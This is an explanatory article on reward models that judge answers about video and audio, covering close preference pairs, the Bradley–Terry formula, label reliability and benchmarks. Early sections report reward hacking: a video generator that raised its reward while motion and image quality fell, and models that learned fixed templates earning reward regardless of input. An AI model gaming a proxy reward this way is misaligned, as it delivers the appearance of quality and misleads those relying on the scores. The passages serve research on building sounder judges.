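# Reward models for video and audio: judging close preference pairs, and training the judges with reinforcement learning

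## What reward models are and how they judge answers about video and audio

A reward model is an AI model that scores the outputs of other AI models, or picks the better of two. Suppose a video clip shows a woman closing a window and then switching off a lamp, and a user asks what she does before leaving the room. One AI answer is "She closes the window, then switches off the lamp." Another is "She switches off the lamp, then closes the window." The answers use the same words in a different order, so a reward model can tell which is right only by using the clip.

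A preference pair consists of two candidate outputs for the same prompt, with a label on the better one. Low-contrast pairs, in which the two outputs are closely matched, are hard for reward models (also called judges) to judge correctly.

### What the verdicts are for

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-N, in which a developer samples several answers to a question, has the judge score them and keeps the top one. Judges also filter poor examples out of training data. In speech synthesis, the alternative to a judge is a panel of human listeners. *REAL* (2026), a paper on judging how lifelike synthetic speech sounds, cites the cost and slowness of large listening tests as the reason for using a judge instead.

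Reward models matter most for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, when developers use them in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to human preferences and then train a second model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The second model learns whatever the reward model favours, including mistakes. If the reward model gives both answers about the window and the lamp the same score, those scores don't teach the second model to get the order of events right.

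In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) distinguish an output's true quality, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy reward that the judge supplies. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward while true quality falls. They attribute this partly to the judge compressing many qualities into one number. Very different outputs can then get the same score, and training drifts towards whichever of them is easiest to produce.

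Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe*, observed this in a video generator. They trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a text-to-video model, against a frozen reward model for 1,000 steps, and the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742. Over the same steps, a separate measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78, and a measure of image quality fell from 67.91 to 64.23. By step 500, the reward model scored generated videos well above real ones, 0.753 against 0.554. The decline may not be as fast with other reward models, because this one scores the generator's noisy internal representation instead of finished frames, which Su and colleagues argue makes it unusually easy to exploit. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports runs in which the reward kept rising while the outputs did worse on an independent check, and some models came to produce fixed templates that earned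 reward whatever the input.

### Judging text answers and judging generated clips

Judges for video and audio do two jobs. One is to compare text answers using a clip as evidence, as in the example of the window and the lamp. The other is to compare clips that AI generators have produced from a prompt and decide which is better.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that includes both understanding tasks, where judges assess text answers about video or audio, and generation tasks, where they assess videos and sounds made from written descriptions. The text answers are about videos of 30 to 358 seconds and sound recordings of about ten seconds. Judges that did well on one understanding task tended to do well on the others, and the same held among generation tasks. Skill at one kind of task is weaker evidence of skill at the other, which is a reason to keep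 their results separate.

The labels also differ in kind. A text answer about a clip is often either right or wrong, and *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this to build preference pairs without asking people which response they preferred. It took questions with known answers and paired a response that reached the correct answer with one that did not. Generated clips rarely have a correct answer. *VA-Judger* (2026), which judges generated videos with sound, covers picture quality, sound quality, fidelity to the prompt, and whether picture and sound belong to the same event. One clip can easily be better than another on one of these criteria and worse on a different one.

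In some speech tasks, audio is both the evidence and what is being judged. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), the judge receives a recording in one language and two spoken translations of it in another. Under the prompt, the judge must ignore the meaning of the translation, pick a winner only if there is a concrete audible difference, and otherwise declare a tie.

### Kinds of judge

Developers usually build a judge from an existing multimodal language model, which takes text together with images, video or sound and predicts the next token (a word fragment or similarly small unit of input). To make a discriminative reward model, they replace the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a number. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-VL Reward* with a seven-billion-parameter model for images and text. Their new layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer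 into a score. A generative reward model keeps the token-predicting layer and writes out a comparison, then a verdict. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists a third family, implicit rewards, in which developers train the answering model directly on preference pairs and build no separate judge.

Discriminative judges are faster than generative ones. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Only Judge Once* that a generative judge produces text token by token, which scales badly to long inputs such as video. But a standard discriminative judge still wastes computation because it scores each answer in a separate run and reprocesses the video each time.

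A generative judge writes an argument that a person can check against the clip, although its verdict may not rest on that argument. Developers can also give it more computation, by letting it reason for longer or by combining several sampled judgments. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) criticises single-score models for being weak on both points. On text, *GRAM* (2025) found that discriminative models also generalised less well than generative ones. It is unclear whether this holds for video. Wei and colleagues trained one judge of each kind from the same base model, and the discriminative one was more accurate on their own benchmark.

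Judges also differ in whether they receive the candidates together. A pairwise judge takes both and returns the better one, while a pointwise judge takes one at a time and scores it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise judging where each candidate needs its own score, and pairwise judging where relative quality matters more. Pairwise judging is attractive for close pairs because the judge can see where the answers differ. Given both answers about the window and the lamp, it can see that the order of events is the one thing to check. A pointwise judge with only the first answer has no sign that order is at issue.

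The number of comparisons grows quickly when a judge compares every pair of answers. Eight answers make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs but need only eight pointwise scores, and 32 answers make 496 pairs but need only 32 scores. Song and colleagues developed their pointwise generative judge largely to avoid making so many comparisons in reinforcement learning. Pairwise judges can also show position bias, a tendency to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second, whatever its quality. Pointwise judges avoid this bias because they see only one answer at a time.

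Whether a judge is generative doesn't determine whether it scores answers separately or together. *CoTTAGE* (2026) describes a generative judge that reasons about one generated audio clip at a time and then scores it. Yang and colleagues built a discriminative judge that takes all the candidates in one input and outputs a score for each. On VideoRewardBench, a set of preference pairs about video, this joint version reached 64.3% accuracy against 60.8% for separate scoring with one base model, and 64.9% against 58.1% with another. It scored four candidates in roughly a quarter of the time. The two versions used different training losses, so the joint input may not account for all of the improvement. The joint version also processes its input from left to right, so the second answer's score can depend on the first answer but not the reverse. Yang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training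 to keep the model from learning a preference for one position.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

A preference label marks the better answer without giving either one a score. To get scores out of such labels, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It converts the difference between two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

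Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

which is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other and large when the scores are the wrong way round.

Suppose the judge gives a score of 1.2 to the correct answer about the window and the lamp, and 0.4 to the reversed one. The score margin, the absolute difference between the scores, is 0.8. The formula gives the correct answer a probability of σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss, with natural logarithms, is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the two scores are swapped, the probability of the correct answer drops to 0.31 and the loss rises to about 1.17. The gradient on the scores also grows, because it is proportional to the probability the judge assigned to the wrong answer, which rises from 0.31 to 0.69.

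Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both does not change the result. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that the size of this shift can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across questions. A developer who keeps all data above a fixed score is relying on a value that training does not determine.

Wang and colleagues left equal and near-equal pairs out of the Skywork-VL training data because they tend to introduce ambiguity. Song and colleagues, working with text, discarded pairs in the lowest band of preference strength, where one answer was at most slightly better. The remaining labels are probably cleaner, but the judge gets little training on the hardest comparisons.

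### How a clip reaches the judge

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, so software must first convert a clip into tokens. For video, it samples some of the frames and discards the rest. Wei and colleagues trained their judges on two frames per second, up to 180 frames per video. Google's Gemini models sample one frame per second by default, according to their documentation.

A vision encoder, a neural network that turns images into tokens, then cuts each frame into small squares. In *OmniGround* (2026), a paper on finding moments in video, the squares measure 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder treats two consecutive frames as one unit and afterwards merges neighbouring squares in blocks of four. Two frames of 448 by 448 pixels therefore make a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 squares, which merging reduces to 256 tokens. At two frames per second, each second of video would take 256 tokens, compared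 with perhaps a dozen for one of the answers about the window and the lamp. Frame rates are kept low to limit the number of tokens, so the judge may never receive an event that falls between two sampled frames. Some recent Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which parts of a video to load and at what frame rate. Google suggests this mode for long videos and keeps fixed sampling for short clips and for cases that need precision across the whole clip.

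The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process for audio in an omni-modal model, one that takes text, images, video and audio. The software resamples the waveform to 16,000 values per second and computes a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder then condenses every 16 columns, or about 160 milliseconds of sound, into one token. At 6.25 tokens per second, a ten-second recording becomes 62 or 63 tokens, and a stressed syllable may occupy only one or two.

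When a clip has both picture and sound, the model has to match the sounds to the images that occurred at the same time. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) explains that the older Qwen2.5-Omni divides the timeline into short chunks and places each chunk's visual tokens just before its audio tokens. Qwen3.5-Omni adds a timestamp in seconds, written as ordinary text, before each piece of video.

Wei and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and the Skywork team all kept the vision encoder frozen while training their judges. Training could change how a judge used the encoder's output, but it could not recover details lost in sampling or in the encoder.

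### Training a judge to write, and what counts as chance

The Bradley–Terry loss suits judges that output numbers, whereas a generative judge has to learn to write judgments. A common first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example judgments from people or a stronger model and train the judge to reproduce them token by token. SFT reliably teaches a format, such as going through fixed criteria before naming a winner. But the standard loss gives every token equal weight, and the verdict may be only one token in a judgment of 300. A judge can therefore become good at imitating the examples without getting much better at picking the right answer.

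In reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own judgments, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can be, for instance, 1 for choosing the answer labelled as better and 0 otherwise. One version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several judgments of the same pair and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average.

However a judge is trained, the usual test is its accuracy on labelled pairs. If the judge must choose and the better answer comes first half the time, guessing gets 50% right, and so does always picking the first answer. This baseline changes with the rules of the test. Jin and colleagues have a harder setting that allows a tie as a third verdict, so uniform guessing gets a third right. Picking the best of four answers at random succeeds 25% of the time. Wei and colleagues collect eight verdicts on each pair, randomly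 swapping the order of the answers, and count the pair as correct only if the right answer gets more of the eight verdicts than the wrong one. They quote 50% as the random baseline, but a judge that chose at random each time would split four to four on 27% of pairs and get only 36% right.

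## What makes a preference pair low-contrast, and how reliable its label is

Researchers can't measure quality directly, so they use a proxy to identify low-contrast pairs, such as scores from other AI models, the source of the two candidates, or votes from people. Different proxies select different pairs, and the labels on those pairs have different sources of error.

### Definitions in use

In *Omni-RRM*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2026) use scores from AI models to identify hard pairs. They trained an omni-modal judge on Omni-Preference, their own dataset of 41,000 preference pairs, each with two text answers to a question about an image, a video or a sound recording. Two teacher models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, each gave both answers a whole-number score from 0 to 10 and named a winner. They then averaged the two scores for each answer and called a pair hard if the averages were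 less than 2 points apart. About 11,600 pairs were hard: 31% of the image pairs, 27% of the video pairs and 25% of the audio pairs.

Kong and colleagues kept only pairs on which both teachers named the same winner, which narrows this band. If each teacher's scores match its verdict, the winner leads by at least one point, so the averaged margin is at least 1 and the hard pairs have margins of 1 or 1.5.

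Work on scientific figures gives some evidence that small score margins mark close pairs. In *ReFigBench* (2026), an AI judge scored figures that AI models had rebuilt as PowerPoint slides. When its scores for two figures differed by less than two points, its choice matched the human one only about half the time. When they differed by more than ten points, it matched 87% of the time. The scoring scale differs from Omni-Preference's, so two points may not mean the same in both. Similar scores can mean that two candidates are equally good or that the judge missed what separates them.

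*VA-Judger* defines closeness by the source of the clips. Its 9,146 hard pairs each contain two clips that the same generator made from the same prompt with different random seeds, the numbers that start its random sampling. Its 4,390 easy pairs come from different generators, one of which had done clearly better in early trials. Using the same generator for both clips prevents a judge from learning to recognise the better generator's style instead of comparing the clips. However, two clips from the same generator are not necessarily equally good.

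To train a reward model for video, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, collected 30,000 pairs of clips, with both clips in each pair made by the same generator. Annotators rated each clip from 1 to 3 on fit to the prompt, motion and visual quality, and the researchers weighted these ratings 2:2:1. If the totals differed by 1 or less, the pair counted as a tie. When the other ratings are equal, a clip that is one step better in motion wins, but a clip that is one step better in visual quality only ties. Whether a pair counts as close therefore depends on how much weight the researchers give each criterion.

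Speech researchers more often identify low-contrast pairs by disagreement among listeners. In *SpeechCritic*, three people choose the better of two spoken translations, and a 2–1 vote marks a low-consensus comparison. On the English–Japanese test set, 116 of the 276 comparisons with three listeners split this way, as did 156 of 292 on the English–Spanish set.

A vote count leaves out how large each listener thought the difference was. *Toward Human-Aligned Judgement of Speech Emotion Similarity* (2026) records both the vote and the perceived size of the difference. Five annotators judge which of two recordings is closer in emotion to a reference, on a seven-point scale from "clearly closer" for one recording, through "same", to "clearly closer" for the other. The vote can be unanimous when the perceived difference is small, as when all five choose "slightly closer" for the same recording,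 and it can be split when every annotator hears a large difference, as when three find one recording clearly closer and two find the other clearly closer.

The definitions give different results even for simple cases, such as the two answers about the window and the lamp. If the teacher detects the order of events, it will probably score the reversed answer several points lower, which makes the pair easy under the Omni-Preference rule. If it misses the order, it will probably give both answers the same score, and the pair will be dropped from the dataset. Three people who can replay the clip would probably vote 3–0 for the correct answer. But the same-generator rule counts the pair as hard if one model wrote both answers.

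Suppose a generator makes two clips of a street musician, and in one the guitar falls silent halfway through. Under the same-generator rule, this pair also counts as hard, although almost everyone would choose the same clip. If one spoken translation has a warmer voice and another has better timing, three listeners may all hear both differences and still split 2–1. An AI teacher might give these translations similar total scores because their strengths offset each other, or very different totals if it gives timing the most weight.

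### Why a close pair is difficult

A judge can fail on a close pair because the difference is hard to perceive, because people's tastes differ, or because the label is wrong. Whether the window or the lamp comes first in a clip is a matter of fact, so a judge that receives more frames or has a better vision encoder is more likely to get it right. Choosing between a warm voice and good timing is a matter of taste, which better perception doesn't settle. If 60% of listeners prefer the warm voice, collecting more labels will confirm that split, and a judge can at best predict it. A wrong label comes from a slip, such as an annotator pressing the wrong button or an AI teacher describing an event that never happened. A correct judgement is then marked wrong in testing, and only relabelling helps.

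Most datasets record only a winner, so nobody can tell these cases apart afterwards. For *SpeechCritic*, however, listeners also compared the translations on five dimensions and could call a tie on each. The table gives the share of English–Japanese test comparisons in which most listeners called a tie, and the share in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

| Dimension | Listeners: tie | Gemini 3.1 Pro: tie |
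|---|---|---|
| Audio artefacts | 88% | 57% |
| Pronunciation and accent | 70% | 21% |
| Speaker's voice | 52% | 10% |
| Timing | 40% | 7% |
| Emotion | 25% | 3% |

Averaged over the five dimensions, listeners called a tie 55.1% of the time and Gemini 19.8%. So in many comparisons, Gemini picked a winner where most listeners heard no clear difference. A judge that never calls a tie will give confident labels to pairs that people can't tell apart.

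Differences in taste may matter less in this dataset. The sum of the listeners' votes on the five dimensions, with equal weight for each, correctly predicted which translation most listeners preferred overall in 93.0% of the English–Japanese development comparisons and 82.6% of the English–Spanish ones. If listeners had disagreed strongly about which dimensions matter, this sum would probably have been a worse predictor.

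### What one label reveals under Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry formula treats a label as a random draw whose odds depend on the score margin. If the better candidate leads by 0.2, it wins each label with probability σ(0.2) ≈ 0.55, so about 45 out of 100 independent labels would favour the other candidate. Those 45 may come from people with different tastes, from people who missed the difference, or from slips, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these causes.

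The table shows how this changes with the margin. The last column is 1 − σ(margin), which is how strongly a correct label pushes the two scores further apart in training.

| Score margin | One label favours the better candidate | Majority of three labels does | Push from a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 57% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 99.9% | 0.02 |

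Three labels per pair are enough at a margin of 2 but of little use at 0.2. At the smaller margin, a developer would need roughly 270 independent labels on a pair for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

Correct labels push the model's scores apart hardest on close pairs, where labels are least reliable. A correct label pushes about 25 times as hard on a pair that the model separates by 0.2 as on one it separates by 4. Suppose that the true margin is 0.2, so 55% of labels favor the better candidate, and that the model currently gives both candidates the same score. Each label then pushes the scores apart with strength 0.5, in the right direction if it favors the better candidate and in the wrong direction otherwise. Over many labels, the average push is 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05 in the right direction, a tenth the size of a single push. With one label per pair, the model gets a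 push of 0.5 in the wrong direction on 45% of such pairs.

A wrong label on an easy pair pushes even harder, with strength 0.98 at a margin of 4. The formula implies that only 2% of such pairs are mislabeled, but it doesn't account for careless annotators, who may make mistakes on easy and hard pairs alike.

How much a pair changes the model depends on the prediction error, which is the push on the scores given in the table, and on the distance between the model's internal representations of the two candidates. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) derives this for reward models that put a linear scoring layer on top of a language model. If the two representations are almost the same, the gradients from the two candidates nearly cancel.

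This weakens the effect of noisy labels on some close pairs but not on others. The two answers about the window and the lamp share all their words, so their representations may be very similar. The model would then learn little from that pair, even though its label is certain. Two clips from different seeds can be equally good but look and sound quite different, so a random label on them can change the model a lot.

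Easy pairs can also harm a reward model, despite their weaker training signal. Cheng and colleagues mixed their same-generator pairs with pairs of one real and one generated video. They argue that a reward model keeps widening the margin on these obvious pairs by using superficial artefacts, and becomes less sensitive to fine differences. To prevent this, they cap the margin at the average for the close pairs, tracked during training, and an obvious pair above the cap contributes no gradient. Without this cap, accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, a set of human preferences between generated videos, fell from 72.24% to 62.15%. Representation distance may explain part of the drop, because a real video and a generated one are probably far apart inside the model.

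### Letting annotators call a tie

Plain Bradley–Terry has no outcome for "equally good". If annotators must choose between two equally good options, the label is random. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older models that add a tie as a third outcome, by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). It also quotes an early concern that some judges' "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences.

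Cheng and colleagues use a version with the same form as Rao and Kupper's. It has a constant k, greater than 1, that controls how common ties are:

P(A preferred) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + k·e^(r_B))

P(B preferred) = e^(r_B) / (k·e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A preferred) − P(B preferred)

With k = 1, ties have zero probability and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Cheng and colleagues set k to 5, so two candidates with equal scores tie with probability 2/3, and each wins with probability 1/6. At a margin of 0.2, the higher-scoring candidate wins 20% of the time, the lower-scoring one wins 14% of the time, and they tie 66% of the time. The higher-scoring candidate needs a margin of about 1.6 to win half the time, and at a margin of 3 it wins 80% of the time.

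A tie label pulls the two scores together with a strength equal to P(A preferred) − P(B preferred), where A has the higher score. This pull is zero when the scores are equal and 0.79 when they differ by 3. Annotators can therefore use ties to teach the model that two candidates are equally good, whereas a forced choice under plain Bradley–Terry always pushes equal scores apart.

This works only if annotators use the tie option. With k = 5 and a margin of 0.2, a label that names a winner produces a gradient of 0.80 with respect to the margin, against 0.45 under plain Bradley–Terry, because the formula treats a win as evidence of a sizeable margin. If annotators guess instead of calling a tie, the version with ties makes the noise worse. It is unclear how Cheng and colleagues combine ties with their cap on obvious pairs. They describe training with the tie version, but the loss they give for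 the capped training contains only plain Bradley–Terry terms.

A tie label can be wrong. In *SoliReward* (2025), annotators checked generated videos one at a time for problems such as deformed bodies. Two videos that both failed might be deformed to very different degrees, so labelling them a tie would wrongly teach the reward model that they are equally good. Adding 150,000 such pairs to training made the reward model less accurate than using only ties between videos that both passed. A video generator trained against the less accurate reward model also produced less realistic human figures, as measured by an automatic benchmark.

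### How often judges and people agree

*VA-Judger* reports two pilot studies of 200 pairs each, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human choices on 80% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones. The 60% figure has a sampling error of about ±7 percentage points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The 60% agreement between Gemini and the annotators is hard to interpret. It could mean that the human labels are all correct and Gemini is right on 60% of the hard pairs, that Gemini is always right and 60% of the human labels are correct, or that each is right 72% of the time and they make independent mistakes (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60%). *VA-Judger* doesn't report how often annotators agree with each other, which would help distinguish these cases. The researchers treated the low agreement as a reason not to trust Gemini's labels, so they had people label all 9,146 hard pairs and mark which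 criteria supported each choice.

*SpeechCritic* measures agreement among people, but some of its figures follow from its definitions. It reports human agreement of 100% on high-consensus comparisons, defined as 3–0 votes, and 66.67% on low-consensus ones, defined as 2–1 votes. Any set of listeners would produce the same figures, even if they voted at random.

Across the whole English–Japanese test set, a randomly chosen listener matches the panel's majority 85.8% of the time. This figure is inflated because the listener's own vote counts toward the majority. If three listeners voted at random, they would be unanimous a quarter of the time and split 2–1 otherwise, so a randomly chosen one would match the majority 75% of the time. The chance baseline for the 85.8% is therefore 75% rather than 50%.

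The share of unanimous votes is more informative: it was 58% for English–Japanese, where coin flips would give 25%. The vote counts imply that two listeners on the same panel agreed about 72% of the time for English–Japanese and 64% for English–Spanish, compared with 50% for coin flips. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) lists comparable figures from earlier work: 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for helpful and harmless text answers, and 60% for music. It warns that such percentages aren't directly comparable across studies and don't show how many raters a reliable label needs.

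A 2–1 vote is weak evidence of which candidate is better. If three listeners vote independently and each picks the better candidate with probability p, a 2–1 majority is right with probability p, the same as a single vote, because two opposite votes cancel out. At p = 0.55, a judge that always picked the better candidate would match only 55% of the labels on split votes. Unanimous votes can also be wrong. At the same p, three listeners agree 26% of the time, and in about a third of those cases they all choose the worse candidate.

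More votes per pair would make the label more reliable, but they are expensive. *SpeechCritic* collected 20 votes on each of 30 comparisons, and it describes 30 comparisons as too few to represent the whole test set.

Dropping contested cases also makes agreement look better. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026) compares AI-generated dialogue with real recordings and allows ties. Its judge gets full credit for matching a human label, half credit if only the judge or only the human chose a tie, and none for the opposite choice. Across six dimensions, the judge's agreement was 65–73% with individual annotators and 66–82% with majority labels, which exclude cases where no two annotators gave the same answer. The improvement comes partly from cleaner labels and partly from an easier set of cases. The scoring is also generous, since a judge that always answered "tie" would get at least 50%.

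### How Omni-Preference gets its labels

Kong and colleagues gave each question to a stronger model and a weaker one to get pairs of answers of different quality without human annotators. They then had the two teachers compare the answers on fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety and decide which was better, rather than assuming it was the stronger model's.

The table shows how often the teachers preferred the weaker model's answer (a reversal), how often they called a tie, and how many pairs Kong and colleagues discarded. Each range spans the results for the two teachers.

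| Material | Stronger and weaker model | Reversals | Ties | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2–7% | 1–2% | 10% |
| Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 14–17% | 2–11% | 17% |
| Video | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 11–17% | 5–11% | 19% |
| Audio | R1-AQA-7B, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 18–20% | 9–10% | 21% |
| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen2-Audio-7B | 25–29% | 8–12% | 27% |
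| Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 28–32% | 4–12% | 29% |

A reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, because a weaker model sometimes gives the better answer. But labeling audio pairs by the models' general strength would be risky, since by the teachers' judgment it would mislabel up to 32% of some audio pairs. The rates may be higher for audio because the models are closer in ability, because the teachers are worse at judging sound, or both, but the table doesn't show which.

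Kong and colleagues then discarded any pair for which the teachers' verdicts differed or either verdict was a tie. They also removed pairs with near-identical answers, pairs in which both answers were poor, and pairs whose written explanation contradicted the verdict.

To check the surviving labels, four annotators reviewed 300 pairs, 100 each for images, video and audio, with roughly equal numbers of hard and easy pairs. The annotators' majority vote matched the teachers' label on 82% of image pairs, 82% of video pairs and 85% of audio pairs, or 83% overall. The annotators also agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Cheng and colleagues report 0.68 for their own annotators, after rounds of practice and discussion.

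Kong and colleagues don't report hard and easy pairs separately, so the 83% figure doesn't show how reliable the labels on hard pairs are. With equal numbers of each, 83% overall could mean 95% on easy pairs and 71% on hard ones, or even 100% and 66%. The annotators also rated the teachers' explanations. If they read these before choosing, the explanations may have swayed them towards the teachers' verdict.

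The discarding rule probably makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it also removes the most ambiguous cases from training. One teacher labeled 10.9% of video pairs as ties, and Kong and colleagues discarded 19.4% of video pairs overall. If both percentages refer to the same initial pairs, that teacher's ties account for more than half of the discarded video pairs. For audio, the equivalent share is between 41% and 49%. Audio has the highest discard rates and the smallest share of hard pairs among those kept, which is consistent with filtering disproportionately removing close pairs.

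Kong and colleagues describe the discarded pairs differently. They had people check a random 5% of the pairs on which the teachers conflicted, and report that hallucinated, inconsistent or malformed outputs dominated, but they give no counts. This may explain the conflicting verdicts, but it doesn't explain the ties, where a teacher rated neither answer as better.

The hard pairs in Omni-Preference are therefore those where two AI models agreed that the same answer was slightly better. If either teacher missed the order of the window and the lamp and rated those answers equal, the judge would never train on that pair. *VA-Judger* uses human labels for every same-generator pair, which keeps such cases in the data but also keeps pairs where another annotator might well have chosen the other clip.

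## Benchmark results on video

A judge can easily miss a small difference in a video because it receives sampled frames instead of continuous footage. Suppose the clip of the woman leaving the room lasts 30 seconds and the judge receives 20 evenly spaced frames. The frames are 1.5 seconds apart, so a half-second event has about a 1 in 3 chance of appearing in one of them (0.5 / 1.5). In an hour-long video sampled at 180 frames, the gap is 20 seconds and the chance drops to 1 in 40.

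A judge doesn't always need to see the event itself, because later frames may show its result. To confirm that the window was closed before the lamp was turned off, it needs only one frame with the window closed and the lamp still on. If that state lasts one second, the sampled frames have a two-in-three chance of including it in the 30-second clip, but only a one-in-20 chance in the hour-long video. Without that frame, the judge sees the window open and the lamp on, then the window closed and the lamp off, which fits both answers equally well. An answer that describes the wrong room is much easier to reject, because almost any frame shows the error.

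### VideoRewardBench

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VideoRewardBench*, tested 28 judges on 1,563 pairs of text answers about videos of up to ten minutes. The pairs cover perception, knowledge, reasoning and safety, and each area has its own way of deciding which answer is better:

- **Perception, long answers (283 pairs).** Three annotators compared descriptions written by AI models and rated how strongly they preferred one. Pairs without a clear majority were dropped. If a question had several pairs, the researchers also dropped the one with the strongest preference, which makes this part harder.
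- **Perception, short answers (413 pairs).** The correct option in a multiple-choice or yes/no question competes with a wrong one.
- **Knowledge and reasoning (516 pairs).** One model answered each question ten times, and the researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Annotators checked the reasoning behind the correct answer.
- **Safety (351 pairs).** A safe response competes with one of similar length that goes along with a harmful request.

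The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the judges. The last column recalculates the overall score without the safety pairs.

| Judge | Frames | Short-answer perception | Reasoning | Safety | Overall | Without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1 per second | 55.9 | 67.3 | 62.7 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 20 | 48.4 | 58.3 | 82.9 | 63.2 | 57.5 |
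| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 32 | 43.8 | 56.5 | 88.0 | 63.0 | 55.8 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 64 | 49.2 | 54.0 | 80.1 | 60.5 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 50 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| R1-Reward | 64 | 40.0 | 30.6 | 47.9 | 39.0 | 36.5 |

The top three judges have nearly equal overall scores, but two of them rank that high because of the safety pairs. A judge may be able to decide many of these pairs without the video. In one, the user asks how to develop the device shown in the clip, and the better response is a refusal. Without the safety pairs, Gemini's lead over Claude grows from 0.4 points to 6.4. Gemini may lead partly because Claude received only 20 frames per video, or one every 30 seconds in a ten-minute video.

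Most judges did badly on perception questions with short answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 55.9%, and most open models scored below 50%. A short answer contains no reasoning to check, so the judge has to work out the answer from the video.

A judge that scores below 50% may still be useful. Zhang and colleagues removed questions that a strong model could answer without the video, and then those that Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly with it. Qwen2-VL-7B therefore got all the remaining questions wrong, and a judge with similar weaknesses will tend to choose the same wrong answers. Ties and missing verdicts probably also lower some scores, because only a verdict that matches the label counts as correct.

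Reinforcement learning did not reliably help on this benchmark. R1-Reward, trained with reinforcement learning on images, scored 15.6 points below its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. UnifiedReward-Think, whose training included video, scored 0.8 points below its base model. By contrast, two LLaVA-Critic models trained with supervised fine-tuning beat their base models by 1.9 and 5.4 points. The judges also differ in base model and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

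R1-Reward's low score also depends on how Zhang and colleagues tested it. They sampled up to nine verdicts per pair, reversed the order of the answers in half of them, and took a majority vote. Going from one verdict to nine raised R1-Reward's accuracy by 14.3 points and its base model's by 5.5. With up to 21 verdicts, the two levelled off at about the same accuracy. Much of R1-Reward's deficit therefore seems to come from inconsistent verdicts, which voting can average out.

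More frames helped some judges but not others. LLaVA-Critic-72B improved from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64, while MM-RLHF-Reward, which writes a critique and then outputs a score, got slightly worse. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on the safety pairs fell by 6% when the number of frames rose from two to 64.

### VURB

The answers in VideoRewardBench average 104 words, but current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Wei and colleagues built the Video Understanding Reward Bench (VURB) to test judges on these longer responses. It covers 440 videos, which last from under a minute to an hour, and has 2,100 pairs of responses, each with one right and one wrong. Five models wrote the responses, which average more than 1,100 words.

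The two responses in each VURB pair differ in length by less than 25% of the shorter one, so a judge gains little by favouring long answers. Three annotators also checked whether each response's reasoning supported its final answer. Any pair that drew an objection was removed, which cut the set from 2,450 to 2,100. VURB doesn't grade how close the pairs are, and two responses may differ in one step or in almost everything.

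A judge votes several times on each pair, with the order randomly swapped, and a tied vote counts as wrong. The table shows accuracy in per cent as the number of votes increases. The coin-flip row is calculated from this voting rule.

| Judge | 2 votes | 4 votes | 6 votes | 8 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.8 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| Seed1.6-VL-Thinking | 54.2 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL-2508 | 45.2 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 56.4 |
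| R1-Reward (8B) | 34.3 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 49.8 |
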